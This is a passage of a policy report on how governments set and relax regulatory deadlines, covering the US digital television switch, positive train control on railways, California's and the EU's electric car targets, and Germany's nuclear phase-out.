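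Congress added $650 million in the economic stimulus law of February 2009. About $490 million of it was for 12.25 million more coupons, and up to $90 million was for education and outreach. NTIA cleared the waiting list, which had grown to more than 4 million coupons, by 21 March. When the program closed in November, people had redeemed about 35 million of the 64.1 million coupons, and TV Technology's *DTV Converter Box Coupon Program Officially Ends* reports that about $455 million remained. The redeemed coupons cost roughly $1.4 billion, only about $60 million over the original ceiling. Most of the shortage came from money set aside for coupons that nobody would use. GAO had foreseen the surge in requests, but its recommendation was about how fast NTIA could process them and would not have raised the ceiling.

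### Four more months

On 8 January, three days after the announcement, President-elect Obama's transition team asked Congress to consider a delay. The Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* sets out the debate. Supporters wanted time to fund the coupons, staff the call centres and fix local reception problems. The FCC's Democratic commissioners wrote that the agency's preparations had been inadequate. Opponents replied that advertisements had been telling the public 17 February for more than a year, and that a new date would confuse people. Stations would also have to pay to run analogue transmitters for longer, and emergency services and wireless companies had made plans to use the airwaves.

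The outgoing commerce secretary, Carlos Gutierrez, proposed keeping the date and letting NTIA commit another $250 million immediately. Judging by the final cost, that would probably have covered the coupons. It would not have fixed reception problems, and many coupons would have arrived only days before the switch.

The Senate passed the DTV Delay Act without a recorded objection. The House voted 258 to 168 for it on 28 January, short of the two-thirds majority that the fast-track procedure required. The House passed a revised version on 4 February, and Obama signed it on 11 February, six days before the old deadline. The Act moved the deadline to 12 June but let stations switch earlier and let emergency services use vacated channels before then. It also added 116 days to the licences of companies that had bought airwaves.

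Nielsen, the company that measures television audiences, tracked the share of homes that were "completely unready", meaning that they would lose all their television.

| Date | Homes completely unready |
|---|---|
| June 2008 | 9.6% |
| August 2008 | 8.9% |
| October 2008 | 7.7% |
| December 2008 | 6.8% |
| January 2009 | 5.7% |
| 1 February 2009 | 5.1% |
| 15 February 2009 | 4.4% |
| 15 March 2009 | 3.6% |
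| 12 April 2009 | 3.2% |
| 10 May 2009 | 2.9% |
| 7 June 2009 | 2.5% |

The number of unready homes halved, from 5.8 million in early February to 2.8 million, according to Advanced Television's *2.8m US homes not ready for switchover* (2009). That is the best argument for the delay. But the share of homes that were unready had fallen by 2.4 percentage points between December and mid-February, when people still expected the signal to stop in February, and it fell by only 1.9 points in the nearly four months that followed. Some of the slowdown was because coupons were short until late March and the remaining homes were probably the hardest to reach. Still, the switch-off itself seems to have prompted most of the remaining homes to get ready. By October 2009 the share was 0.5%, so some of the 3 million homes that got ready during the delay would probably have done so within weeks of a February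 switch.

Readiness for the switch varied by race, age and income. On 10 June 2009, 5.1% of African-American households were unready, compared with 4.3% of Hispanic, 3.1% of Asian and 1.9% of white households. Older people, whom Congress had particularly worried about, were the most prepared age group. In a GAO survey in spring 2008, 19% of households earning less than $50,000 were at risk of losing all television service, compared with 7% of those earning more than $100,000. GAO also found that households in mainly black or Hispanic areas were less likely to redeem the subsidy coupons they received, although they had equal access to them.

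### What happened when the signals stopped

The FCC had rehearsed the switch in Wilmington, North Carolina, on 8 September 2008. About 14,000 of the market's roughly 180,000 homes with television relied on an aerial. The FCC's helpline took 1,828 calls in five days. Only 5% of the callers had not known about the switch, while 18% had trouble with their converter box and 23% with their aerial or reception. The largest group, 30%, lived outside the market, some as far away as Myrtle Beach and Raleigh. They had lost Wilmington's NBC station because its digital signal covered a smaller area than its analogue one.

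A weak analogue signal gives a fuzzy but watchable picture, whereas a weak digital signal gives no picture. The FCC estimated that about 5% of viewers with aerials might need a new aerial for this reason. After the Wilmington trial, the FCC and NTIA put less effort into announcing the switch date and more into persuading people to try their converter boxes in advance.

After the Delay Act, 17 February served as a second trial, because hundreds of stations, mostly in smaller markets, still ended analogue broadcasts by that day. By early June, 784 stations had stopped. Where every affiliate of the four big networks in a market wanted to stop early, the FCC made at least one keep broadcasting local news and emergency information in analogue.

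The last 971 full-power stations switched to digital on 12 June. More than 112 million of the 114.5 million homes with television were ready. NTIA took over 380,000 calls that day, a record, and the FCC took more than 900,000 between 8 and 15 June. Of the FCC's callers on 14 June, 28% wanted help with converter boxes, 26% could not receive a particular station and 23% had wider reception problems. The most persistent complaints came from places where a station had moved its digital signal to a lower frequency band on the day of the switch. The FCC had predicted that 401 stations would each lose at least 2% of the people their analogue signal had covered. Members of Congress introduced bills to subsidise aerials and relay transmitters, because a converter box could not help a home that the signal no longer reached.

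Britain applied Wilmington's approach to the whole country, switching region by region between 2008 and 2012 so that each region could learn from the one before. In 2002 its government had said it would end analogue broadcasts once at least 95% of households could receive digital ones, a stricter test than the American one. A help scheme provided and installed equipment for older and disabled people, whereas Americans had to apply for a coupon, find a shop and connect the box themselves. The United States added free home installation only in the last months, with contractors able to do 200,000 visits. The British approach was slower, though, and kept some of the airwaves occupied until the last region had finished.

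### The stations that stayed analogue

The 2009 deadline did not apply to low-power stations, which serve small areas, or to translators, which relay full-power stations' signals to places the signals would not otherwise reach. Congress set no deadline for either, but it set aside up to $65 million to help the many rural ones buy digital equipment.

The coupon scheme undermined this exemption. Many of the converter boxes it paid for blocked analogue signals, so a household that installed one to watch the big stations could lose the small ones. NTIA allowed manufacturers to let analogue signals through but did not require them to, because it feared higher prices and interference. The Community Broadcasters Association, which represented low-power stations, said the boxes could put many of its members out of business. It asked a federal court to stop sales of the boxes, but the court dismissed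 the case in May 2008.

In August 2008 the Senate passed a bill to let stations within 50 miles of the Mexican border stay analogue until 2013, because many viewers there could keep watching Mexican analogue channels and so had less reason to convert. Many English-language stations opposed the bill, arguing that if some stations stayed analogue, competition would force the others to do the same. In the end, the June 2009 deadline applied to every full-power station, including those near the border.

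In 2011 the FCC gave low-power stations and translators a "hard deadline" of 1 September 2015 to end analogue broadcasts. According to Next TV's *FCC Reminds Class as of Sept. 1 DTV Deadline*, only Class A stations had to meet it, and the FCC suspended the date for the others. The FCC was preparing another auction of television airwaves, after which many stations would have to change channels. It set the new deadline at 51 months after that auction closed (Federal Register, 2016), which was 13 July 2021. This date was again conditional, but the stations could not postpone it by being unready.

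Even so, shortly before the deadline, more than 1,000 analogue stations had neither switched nor applied for permission to build digital equipment, according to the National Association of Broadcasters' notice *Analog TV Translators and LPTV Stations Must Go Dark on July 13*. Any that still had no digital authorisation on the day would lose their licences. The FCC offered others up to 180 extra days to finish building, but they had to stop analogue broadcasts in the meantime. It let 15 stations in Alaska, part of a state network that serves rural and Native communities, stay analogue until 10 January 2022.

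## The US deadline for automatic train braking

In 2008 the US Congress ordered railways to install positive train control, an automated system that stops a train when its driver fails to, by the end of 2015. Congress postponed the deadline shortly before it arrived, as it had with analogue television, but this time it made part of the extra time depend on work the railways had already done. They finished in December 2020. Regulators have also set deadlines for the equivalent system in cars, automatic emergency braking.

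### How the system stops a train

The law lets railways choose the technology for positive train control, which it defines as a system designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments at excessive speed, trains entering a stretch of track where people are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) describes the version of automatic braking that the big freight railways chose. A computer on the locomotive finds the train's position by satellite and matches it to a database of the track. Radio units beside the line report the state of signals and switches, and a central office sends the speed limits and how far the train may go. The computer calculates the distance the train needs to slow down or stop, warns the driver before braking must begin, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond.

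In December 2017 an Amtrak passenger train approached a curve near DuPont, Washington, where the speed limit dropped from 79 to 30 miles an hour. It was doing 78 when it left the track and fell onto a motorway, and three passengers died. The automatic braking system on that line was not yet working. If it had been, it would have warned the driver and then applied the brakes, according to *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* (Sumwalt, 2018). Sumwalt chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. If a train can lose half a metre per second of speed every second, slowing from 78 miles an hour (34.9 metres per second) to 30 (13.4) takes (34.9² − 13.4²) ÷ (2 × 0.5), or about 1,040 metres, so the warning must come more than a kilometre before the curve.

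### A date between two bills

The NTSB first called for such a system after a 1969 collision in Connecticut. Over the next five decades it investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented, in which 305 people died, according to Trains, a railway magazine. Railways developed early versions in the 1980s but abandoned them. They had little commercial reason to continue, as the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) explains. In 2009 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, estimated that the system would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, and would prevent about $90 million a year in accident losses. The system does not protect trespassers or people at road crossings, who account for about 95% of deaths on American railways.

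In 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill that set a deadline of the end of 2014 and allowed two-year extensions. The Senate passed a narrower bill in August 2008, with a deadline of the end of 2018. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train driver in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles, who had been texting, missed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Five weeks later the president signed a law that set the deadline at the end of 2015 and did not let the FRA extend it. The law covered main lines with regular passenger trains, and the largest freight railways' busy lines that carried cargo poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine.

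### Why the railways were late

In 2015, 20 of the 29 railways that GAO interviewed expected to finish one to five years late, and three more could not give a date. Much of the technology did not exist in 2008. Railways had to combine more than 20 major components, and suppliers were still inventing many of them. Only two companies were making the software that links trains to the central office. In 2013 the railways expected the final version of that software in 2014, but it was still in testing in September 2015. Of the five railways that expected to equip their own lines on time, four were not using the big freight railways' system.

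American trains often run on other companies' tracks, so the law required every system to work with the others. A railway could equip its own lines and locomotives and still be unable to comply because it also ran trains on a neighbour's unequipped track. One large freight railway had 260 "tenants" (companies that run trains on another's line) and had to decide whether each tenant needed the equipment.

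The system also needed radio spectrum. The big freight railways had jointly bought licences, but in April 2015 more than half of the commuter railways still lacked the spectrum they needed. Some licence holders would not sell, and others asked for terms the railways considered unfair, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015).

Antennas caused a delay that the FRA had not foreseen. In 2013 the FCC, which had also run the television switch, learned that freight railways had put up about 10,000 radio poles without the reviews that protect the environment, historic places and tribal sites. It asked them to stop building while it designed a faster review process, and the railways lost at least a year.

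Five of the 13 commuter railways that GAO interviewed said lack of money was a problem, and some put bridge repairs first. Between the 2011 and 2015 budget years, the president requested about $5.2 billion for automatic braking, but Congress provided $42 million. The FRA found some $650 million in other grant programmes and in 2015 lent New York's transport authority $967 million. By 2020 federal grants and loans had reached about $3.4 billion. Reyes (2018), testifying for the FRA, put the industry's cost at more than $14 billion, with upkeep of at least $2 billion a year, or 15–20% of the capital cost.

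The FRA was another bottleneck, because it had to certify each system before a railway could use it. A safety plan could run to more than 5,000 pages, and the agency took about seven months to review the first. By August 2015 it had received three of the 38 plans it needed.

### The threat to stop the trains

The railways had warned since 2012 that they would miss the deadline, but attempts in Congress that year to postpone it failed. METRO Magazine reported that a new push for an extension in 2015 stalled after an Amtrak train took a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph that May and eight passengers died. The NTSB said that positive train control would have prevented the crash, so an extension now looked like a reward for leaving such a curve unprotected. The Senate still passed a transport bill that summer that allowed up to three more years, but the House seemed unlikely to take it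 up, according to Claims Journal's *Railroads Warn of System Disruptions as Safety Deadline Nears* (2015).

In September several railways warned that they might stop running some trains on 1 January 2016. Norfolk Southern's chief executive wrote to John Thune, chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, that the company was considering refusing toxic cargo and barring passenger trains from its network (Squires, 2015). Progressive Railroading reported that Chicago's commuter railway had told passengers there was a "strong possibility" it could not run in 2016. Thune had partly invited these warnings by writing to the railways in August to ask what would happen without an extension.

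The railways had reasons beyond bargaining to say they would stop. The FRA could fine them $15,000 a day for each locomotive that led a train on a protected line without the equipment, or $25,000 if the breach was wilful. A railway running 1,000 such locomotives could owe $15 million a day. Squires also feared that after a crash, victims' lawyers would treat the missed deadline as proof of negligence. But the railways could instead have kept running and contested the fines, since the FRA had said it would take each railway's progress into account. It is not known whether they would have stopped.

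The shutdown threat was serious because most American passenger trains run on track that freight companies own. Virginia Railway Express (2015), a commuter line near Washington, had fully funded its $10.5 million share of the work and still expected to shut down without an extension. Transport Secretary Anthony Foxx said he had to enforce the deadline unless Congress acted (Roll Call's *Railroad Shutoff Threats Complicate Train Technology Deadline* (2015)). Voters could now blame Congress if commuters were stranded or water companies ran out of chlorine. Both houses passed an extension by large majorities, and President Obama signed it on 29 October, two months before the deadline.

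The railroads had invested in automatic braking rather than holding back to make the regulator give in. Norfolk Southern alone had spent nearly $1 billion. But with the system only half built, enforcing the deadline would have harmed the public almost as much as if nobody had started, so the investment did not keep the deadline in place. Some extension was probably unavoidable by the autumn of 2015, and the railroads' threat to halt service mainly made Congress grant one quickly.

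### Extra time with conditions

The big freight railways wanted one new date for everybody, partly because a company that finished first might suffer the teething troubles alone. The FRA and GAO preferred extensions case by case. The 2015 law did both. It moved the deadline for every railway to the end of 2018, the date in the Senate's 2008 bill, and allowed up to two more years for a railway that by then had:

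- installed all the hardware in its plan
- acquired all the radio spectrum it needed
- trained its staff
- started running trains with the system on trial, over most of the required lines for Amtrak and the largest freight railways, or on at least one stretch for most others

The FRA had to grant the extra time to any railway that met these tests, but it could not extend the deadline past 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems*, each railway also had to submit a new plan within 90 days, stating how much of each kind of hardware it would install and how many employees it would train by the end of each year. Each railway had to report its progress annually, and the government had to publish the reports. The FRA could fine a railway for missing a yearly total, years before the final deadline. Railways set these totals themselves, because the law barred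 the agency from approving or rejecting the plans.

The FRA had required plans and annual reports since 2010, but GAO found the old reports too patchy to show how individual railways were doing. The yearly totals gave the FRA something definite to enforce. In 2017 it fined railways that had missed their hardware totals for 2016 and sent letters of concern to state governors, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background*. In 2018 it threatened 13 railways with fines of $27,904 per violation and offered $250 million in grants at about the same time (AASHTO Journal's *FRA Puts More Pressure on Railroads to Comply with PTC Requirements*). Its quarterly figures that year showed nine commuter railways at risk of not qualifying for an extension. By the end of the year, all 41 railways had filed documents stating that they had either finished or qualified for an extension.

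The nine commuter railways are the best evidence that the conditions worked, but there is also good evidence that most railways would have finished at about the same time without the conditions. Before the extension, most railways GAO interviewed already expected to finish between 2016 and 2020, and the commuter railways' association projected 2020 for all its members. Several told GAO that an extension would not change their schedules. The number of freight locomotives with at least some of the equipment had risen from 2,623 in 2011 to 13,110 at the end of 2014, before any railway faced a fine for missing a yearly total. The conditions therefore probably kept the slowest railways from falling further behind, but probably did not determine when the industry as a whole finished. Preventing further delays still mattered, because the central software had already missed one forecast and one late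 railway could hold up its neighbours.

The tests also separated work a railway could mostly do alone from work that depended on others. Railways had to finish buying hardware and training staff in 2018, but could continue testing with other companies. Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2019) reported that by March 2019 only 38 of the 227 pairs of track owners and tenants had systems that worked together. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. The final deadline was five years later than the one in the 2008 law.

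### Small railways and quiet lines

The 2020 total was smaller than Congress had first intended. The 2008 law covered about 70,000 miles. The FRA at first required a line to pass two risk tests before a railway could leave it out by rerouting its toxic cargo. The industry's association sued, and the FRA dropped the tests in a settlement. From 2012 a railway could leave out any line that would carry neither passengers nor toxic cargo by the end of 2015, which removed about 10,000 miles from the requirement.

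Other exceptions covered lines with light traffic. On a smaller railway's line with signals, for example, the FRA could waive the requirement if the line carried less than 15 million tons of freight a year and no more than 12 passenger trains a day. Large stations where trains move at 20 miles an hour or less could also be exempt. In 2016 a train overran the end of the track at such a station in Hoboken, New Jersey, killing one person and injuring more than 100. However, the NTSB considers the system poorly suited to stations.

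Small railways that ran trains on the big companies' protected lines had to equip their locomotives only for trips of 20 miles or more on those lines. They had until 2020 to do so, and the 2015 law added three years. The equipment cost about $55,000 per locomotive, and some small railways ran second-hand locomotives worth $75,000. Once the mandate was complete, the system would cover only about 58,000 of the country's 134,000 route miles, by Sumwalt's figures, and Amtrak would still run trains on more than 1,400 miles without it.

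### Crashes during the delay

Between the passage of the 2008 law and September 2018, the NTSB investigated 22 accidents that the system could have prevented, which killed 29 people and injured more than 500. Most of the deaths in the accidents that Sumwalt described to Congress came before the original deadline, including three in Oklahoma in 2012, four in the Bronx in 2013 and the eight in Philadelphia. Railroads on schedule to meet that deadline might have equipped those lines before the accidents, but the law did not require them to. Two of the fatal crashes he described, at DuPont and near Cayce, South Carolina, came after the end of 2015. In the Cayce crash, in February 2018, an Amtrak train ran through a misplaced switch into a parked freight train, killing two crew members.

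At Cayce, the freight company CSX had turned off the signals so that workers could install positive train control. Drivers therefore depended on staff to set the switches correctly and report them accurately. The NTSB blamed CSX's safety planning and its workers' mistakes, and found that the failure to finish the system had contributed to the crash (ABC Columbia's *NTSB* (2019)). Two freight trains had collided in Wyoming in 2016 in similar circumstances. After Cayce, the NTSB urged the FRA to require that, after staff reset a switch during such work, the next train approach it slowly. Two months later, the FRA proposed voluntary guidance instead.

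## California's electric car quota and later dates for ending petrol car sales

In 1990, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, set a quota for cars with no tailpipe emissions. They had to make up 2% of the cars each large carmaker produced for sale in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, which no large carmaker was then mass-producing. The quota was the world's first large-scale attempt of its kind, according to *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026), an opinion piece in Davis Vanguard.

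CARB dropped the first quotas before they took effect. In 2022 it adopted a new quota that would rise to 100% in 2035, and in 2023 the European Union agreed to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars, also in 2035. Congress has since blocked California's second rule, and the EU is close to weakening its own.

### Why California dropped the early years

The first quota applied to seven carmakers (Chrysler, Ford, General Motors, Honda, Mazda, Nissan and Toyota) and did not require anyone to buy the cars. Medium-sized carmakers had no quota until 2003, and the smallest were exempt.

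CARB reviewed the programme every two years. For the 1996 review, it asked four battery experts whether the technology would be ready for 1998. They reported in December 1995 that advanced batteries would reach the market in 2000 or 2001. Until then, most electric cars would run on lead-acid batteries, the heavy type used to start petrol engines.

CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* includes a comment that General Motors' EV1 could go 60 to 70 miles on a charge, cost two to three times as much as a similar petrol car, and needed a new set of batteries, at about $2,000, every two or three years. CARB replied that the limits of the technology and of consumer acceptance were key reasons for changing the rule.

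Supporters of the quota pointed to a small manufacturer, Solectria, whose car could travel up to 240 miles on nickel-metal hydride batteries. They also cited a forecast that one factory would make 20,000 such battery packs a year by 2001. CARB answered that this would supply less than half of the roughly 50,000 electric cars the 5% quota would require that year.

That estimate implies a first quota of roughly 20,000 cars in 1998. The seven companies had told CARB in confidence that they could build more than 14,000 a year by then, so they could have met perhaps 70% of the quota. CARB was more worried about demand. It feared that disappointing cars would "poison" the market, and that having to reverse the policy in 1998 would delay electric cars by much more than the five years it proposed to wait.

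Carmakers and oil companies had campaigned against the quota. One commenter accused them of secretly working together to discredit electric cars, and complained that CARB had accepted their case uncritically. CARB said it had considered the industry's information but had based its decision on whether the technology was ready. The experts' forecast supports CARB's account, although the campaign probably made the decision easier.

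After more than 4,000 written comments and almost nine hours of testimony, the board voted unanimously in March 1996 to drop the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but keep the 10% quota for 2003 (CARB's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*). Congress added yearly targets when it gave the railways more time in 2015, whereas California removed its interim milestones, so carmakers would have to go from no required electric cars in 2002 to roughly 100,000 in 2003.

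In 1996, CARB replaced the early quotas with contracts with the seven companies. The companies promised to build enough electric cars to meet demand, to test advanced batteries in customers' cars, and to sell cleaner petrol cars in the other 49 states. CARB needed the last promise because it had counted the quota's benefits in a smog plan submitted to EPA. Dropping the early years without replacing those benefits would have put federal approval of the plan at risk, which made the quota harder to relax.

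### What was left by 2003

CARB loosened the 2003 quota three times. In 1998 it allowed partial credit for extremely clean cars that still burned petrol (*2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes*, 2004). At its next review it kept the mandate, but was concerned about the small number of electric cars available, uncertain demand and high costs (*ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*). In 2001 it halved the share of cars that had to be fully electric, to 2%. WardsAuto saw this as an apparent admission that batteries were still too expensive and did not perform well enough (*California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers*, 2001).

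The carmakers went to court anyway. The 2001 version gave credit for hybrids, which combine a petrol engine with an electric motor. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler argued that this amounted to regulating fuel economy, which federal law reserves for the national government. The Justice Department supported them, and in 2002 a federal judge barred CARB from enforcing the programme. Automotive Fleet (2003) reported the following March that CARB had proposed to let companies sell more hybrids and hydrogen fuel-cell cars instead of battery cars, starting with 2005 models. The two sides settled later that year.

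### Failure or head start

The 1990 quota failed to meet its own deadlines. CARB abandoned the 1998 deadline in 1996, and by 2003 a rule intended to put battery cars on the road had become mostly a rule about cleaner petrol cars. According to Legal Planet (2024), an environmental law blog, the technology did not advance as quickly as regulators had expected.

The deadline may instead have made companies do research they would otherwise have done later or not at all. CARB argued in 1996 that its 1990 decision had been a signal to developers and had led to significant advances, and according to the comments it received, some carmakers agreed. CARB (2026) lists the first EV1 leases in 1996 and the first leases of Honda's EV Plus in 1997. The EV Plus was the first battery car from a major carmaker that did not use lead-acid batteries. The timing of both cars fits this explanation. They came out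 after the board had dropped the 1998 quota, but cars take years to develop, so most of the work must have taken place while the quota was still law.

This evidence has weaknesses, partly because CARB was defending its own record. General Motors had also shown a prototype of the EV1 in January 1990, months before the board adopted the rule, so the quota cannot have started that project, though it may have kept it going. Legal Planet says only that the mandate "may have sparked" the car.

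The case is weaker still for hybrids. The 1990 rule gave them no credit, and Toyota began selling its Prius in Japan in 1997, before California changed the rule to favour them. The credits California added may have helped hybrids sell, but they came too late to have prompted the original research.

The quota failed on its stated dates, but it probably sped up work on batteries in the early 1990s, though nobody can say by how much. CARB held that the rule had pushed the technology forward and that its own 1990 forecast of when electric cars would be ready had been wrong.

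The quota could have this effect only while carmakers expected it to be enforced. After the 1996 reprieve they had reason to expect another, and they got three more. Governments instead tightened the CFC phase-out, partly because the chemical companies were much closer to a substitute. Nobody in 1990 could say when a battery would make an electric car as useful as a petrol one.

### The permission behind California's 2035 rule

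Electric cars were much better by the time California made its second attempt. The 2022 rule required 35% of new cars to be zero-emission in the 2026 model year, 68% in 2030 and 100% in 2035, with a limited share allowed for plug-in hybrids, which can also run on petrol. Meeting these targets would still have required an exponential increase in electric car sales, according to Legal Planet.

The rule also needed federal permission. The Clean Air Act stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but lets California do so if EPA grants it a waiver. Other states may then copy California's standards, and several copied this one. EPA granted the waiver in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration.

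Congress revoked California's waiver within six months. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress repeal a federal agency's recent rules by a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. The Trump administration's EPA sent the waiver to Congress as if it were such a rule. GAO, the congressional auditor, and the Senate's parliamentarian had both advised that a waiver is not a rule, but Congress voted for repeal anyway, after lobbying by Toyota, General Motors and others. The president signed the resolution in June 2025.

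California sued, and the case was still pending in September 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). A second dispute followed in June 2026, when EPA sent Congress four more California waivers, which cover cars, trucks, and lawn and garden equipment. One of the waivers dates from 2009. On 2 September, federal judge Beryl Howell ordered EPA to restore the earlier position, weeks before lawmakers expected to vote.

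The Congressional Review Act generally allows Congress to cancel rules but not orders, which are decisions on a particular case (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*). EPA had reclassified its waivers from orders to rules. Howell found that California was likely to win, and accused the agency of asking her to "engage in Orwellian doublethink".

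Howell's reasoning helps California in its earlier case over the 2035 rule, but that case is harder because California is asking a court to undo a vote Congress has already taken, whereas Howell stopped an agency from asking for a vote. If California loses, a later president could not simply grant the waiver again, because the Congressional Review Act bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form without a new law.

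Federal authorities made California's 2035 rule unenforceable, as a federal judge had done with the quota in 2002. The state itself has never decided that the date was wrong. A carmaker deciding whether to prepare for such a deadline has to estimate the probability that the state will keep its date and the probability that the federal permission will survive. If each is 70% and the two are independent, the deadline has a 49% chance of applying. A national election can also suddenly change the second probability, however committed the state is. *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards* (Beamer, 2026) describes the permission as a decades-old exemption, and its age may have made it look safer than it was.

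### The European rule and its review

The EU's 2035 rule is in trouble even though the EU needed nobody's permission to make it. The rule limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of all the new cars a company sells, and the limit falls to zero in 2035, but it does not ban petrol cars. For each gram per kilometre over its limit, a company pays €95 multiplied by the number of cars it sold. Under a limit of zero, each petrol car that emits 110 grams per kilometre would cost its maker €10,450, which is enough to end most sales but not those of expensive sports cars.

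Carmakers that register fewer than 1,000 new cars a year in the EU are exempt from its emissions targets, and those that register between 1,000 and 10,000 can apply for their own target, but only until the end of 2035. The exemption has little effect on emissions because these companies sell so few cars, and the 2035 date for ending petrol car sales has never depended on it.

The review clause in the 2023 law mattered more. It required the European Commission to examine in 2026 whether the targets were still appropriate, and to propose changes if necessary. Governments used the Montreal Protocol's reviews to bring deadlines forward, but reviews in California in 1996 and in Europe now have led towards looser requirements. A review gives anyone unhappy with a deadline a set time to press for a change. With CFCs, that included American companies that expected to profit from substitutes, while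 with cars it was mainly the companies with the most to lose.

In December 2025, ahead of the review planned for 2026, the Commission proposed a cut of 90% instead of 100% after pressure from Germany, Italy and the car industry. Carmakers would have to make up for the other 10% with low-carbon steel made in the EU, or with biofuels and synthetic fuels. The proposals have become weaker since then.

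| Version | Cut in new cars' emissions by 2035 | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Law of 2023, still in force | 100% | Nothing left to offset |
| Commission, December 2025 | 90% | Carmakers must offset it |
| France and Germany, October 2026 | 90% | No duty to offset it |
| Parliament's environment committee, November 2026 | 87.5% | Steel credits available, up to a cap |

Suppose the 2021 average was 110 grams per kilometre. A 90% cut would make the 2035 limit 11 grams, which a company could meet if a tenth of its sales were petrol cars emitting 110 grams and the rest were electric. If it sold plug-in hybrids with an official figure of 33 grams instead of petrol cars, they could make up a third of its sales. The official figure depends on an assumption about how much of the time drivers run these cars on electricity. If regulators changed that assumption and the figure rose to 55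 grams, the share would fall to a fifth. The assumption could therefore matter almost as much as the 90% target, and France and Germany want no revision of it before 2030 (Clean Energy Wire's *Critics warn Franco-German EU car emissions deal would weaken domestic carmakers* (2026)).

The committee approved its text by 48 votes to 30. The text would also lower the 2035 target for vans to 80% and count each small electric car made in the EU as 1.4 cars in a company's average (The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026)). The full Parliament was due to vote in December. The member governments were still seeking a common position at the start of that month, and on 7 December Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026) reported new plans to drop the duty to offset. Parliament and the governments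 must then agree on one text. Until they do, the law requires a 100% cut, although none of the proposals under negotiation would keep that target.

### Why a distant date is fragile

Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) calls the committee's vote a U-turn from 2023. The EU agreed to the deadline twelve years in advance, with European elections due in 2024, 2029 and 2034. The politicians who set the date could take credit for it immediately, but most of them will have left office before anyone has to comply, leaving their successors with the burden of a promise they did not make.

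Elections are only part of the explanation, because France has had the same president throughout. Interests also changed. Germany now argues that its carmakers need more time because they face Chinese competition and American tariffs. According to Amelang (2026), in *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout*, France changed its position and supported Germany on cars in exchange for German support for strict "Buy European" rules on public subsidies and purchases. A deadline nine years away is easy to trade away because almost nobody loses anything on the day of the deal.

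A few companies do lose when the rules are relaxed. The German steel industry association objected that dropping the offsets would weaken the incentive to use low-carbon steel. Carmakers that invested early in electric models had already protested when the Commission relaxed nearer-term targets in 2025. But the German carmakers' association complained that the Franco-German deal did not go far enough. Few companies have yet invested so much in meeting the 2035 deadline that they would fight for it, and each sign that the date may move gives them less reason to invest.

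California's 2022 rule set its first milestone only four years away, and carmakers lobbied Congress for relief as it approached, so a nearer deadline would not necessarily have solved the problem.

Institutions still affect how quickly a deadline can be dropped. Congress cancelled California's permission with one resolution, less than six months after EPA had granted it. In the EU, the Commission must propose a change and both Parliament and the national governments must accept it, so the old rule is still law a year after the Commission's proposal. This slower process gives some protection against a sudden reversal, but carmakers plan according to what they expect the law to be.

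## Germany's nuclear exit and the compensation of owners

Unlike the carmakers, who wanted their deadlines relaxed, Germany's nuclear companies went to court over a deadline that had been made stricter. The country's last three reactors shut down on 15 April 2023, fifteen weeks after the final date in a 2011 law. The state paid about €2.4 billion to four companies that owned the technology, whereas public money in the American television switch went to viewers.

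### Two reversals in eight months

In 2000 and 2001 the federal government and the power companies agreed to end nuclear power, and a law of April 2002 made the agreement binding. The law gave each reactor an allowance of electricity it could still generate, and the reactor had to close once it had used that up, rather than on a fixed date. Companies could move unused allowances from older reactors to newer ones. Lawmakers calculated the allowances from an operating life of 32 years, which they thought long enough for owners to recover their investment and earn an adequate profit. The allowances totaled 2,623 terawatt-hours (TWh), or about 262 years of output from a single reactor.

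After the 2009 election a new government wanted to keep nuclear power for longer as a "bridging technology". In December 2010 parliament added 1,804 TWh to the reactors' generation allowances, which gave them about 12 more years on average. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactor cores to melt down at Fukushima in Japan. Five days later the German government announced a moratorium, and in August a new law cancelled the additional allowances. The law also gave every reactor a closing date for the first time, the last at the end of 2022. Eight reactors closed in 2011, according to Greentech Media's *Germany settles nuclear phase-out legal disputes for $2.9B*.

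Because Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, parliament postponed the final shutdown and let the last three reactors run through the winter.

### What the state could do without paying

E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law as a violation of their right to property. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) mostly upheld the law.

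Under the German constitution, the state must compensate an owner whose property it expropriates. The court held that expropriation requires the state to acquire the property, for itself or for someone else. When the state closes a reactor, nobody acquires anything, so the 2011 law only restricted how owners could use their property. The state can normally impose such a restriction without paying compensation if the restriction is proportionate, treats owners equally and respects expectations that the law itself created. Lawmakers have particular freedom over nuclear power because an accident could be so severe and the waste problem remains unsolved.

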